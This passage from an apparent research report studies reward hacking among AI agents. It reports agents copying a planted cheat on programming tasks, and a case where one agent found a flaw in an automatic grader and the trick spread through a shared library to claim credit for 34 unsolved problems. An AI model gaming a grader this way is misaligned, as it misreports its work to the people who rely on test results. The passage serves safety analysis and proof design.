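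The effect varied between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, which is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 3.5%. In networks of 256, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

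A case at Google DeepMind suggests that cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 agents working together on 71 open problems had correctly solved 37 of them in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through the shared library and the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. A Markov chain fitted to data from the first hour would have contained no cheating.

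If the world model's set of possible behaviours allows any agent to cheat at any time, it covers the case where they all cheat, even though it doesn't predict that they will. The proof then has to show that even this would cause no harm, for example because passing tests that the agents could see is not enough for code to reach users.
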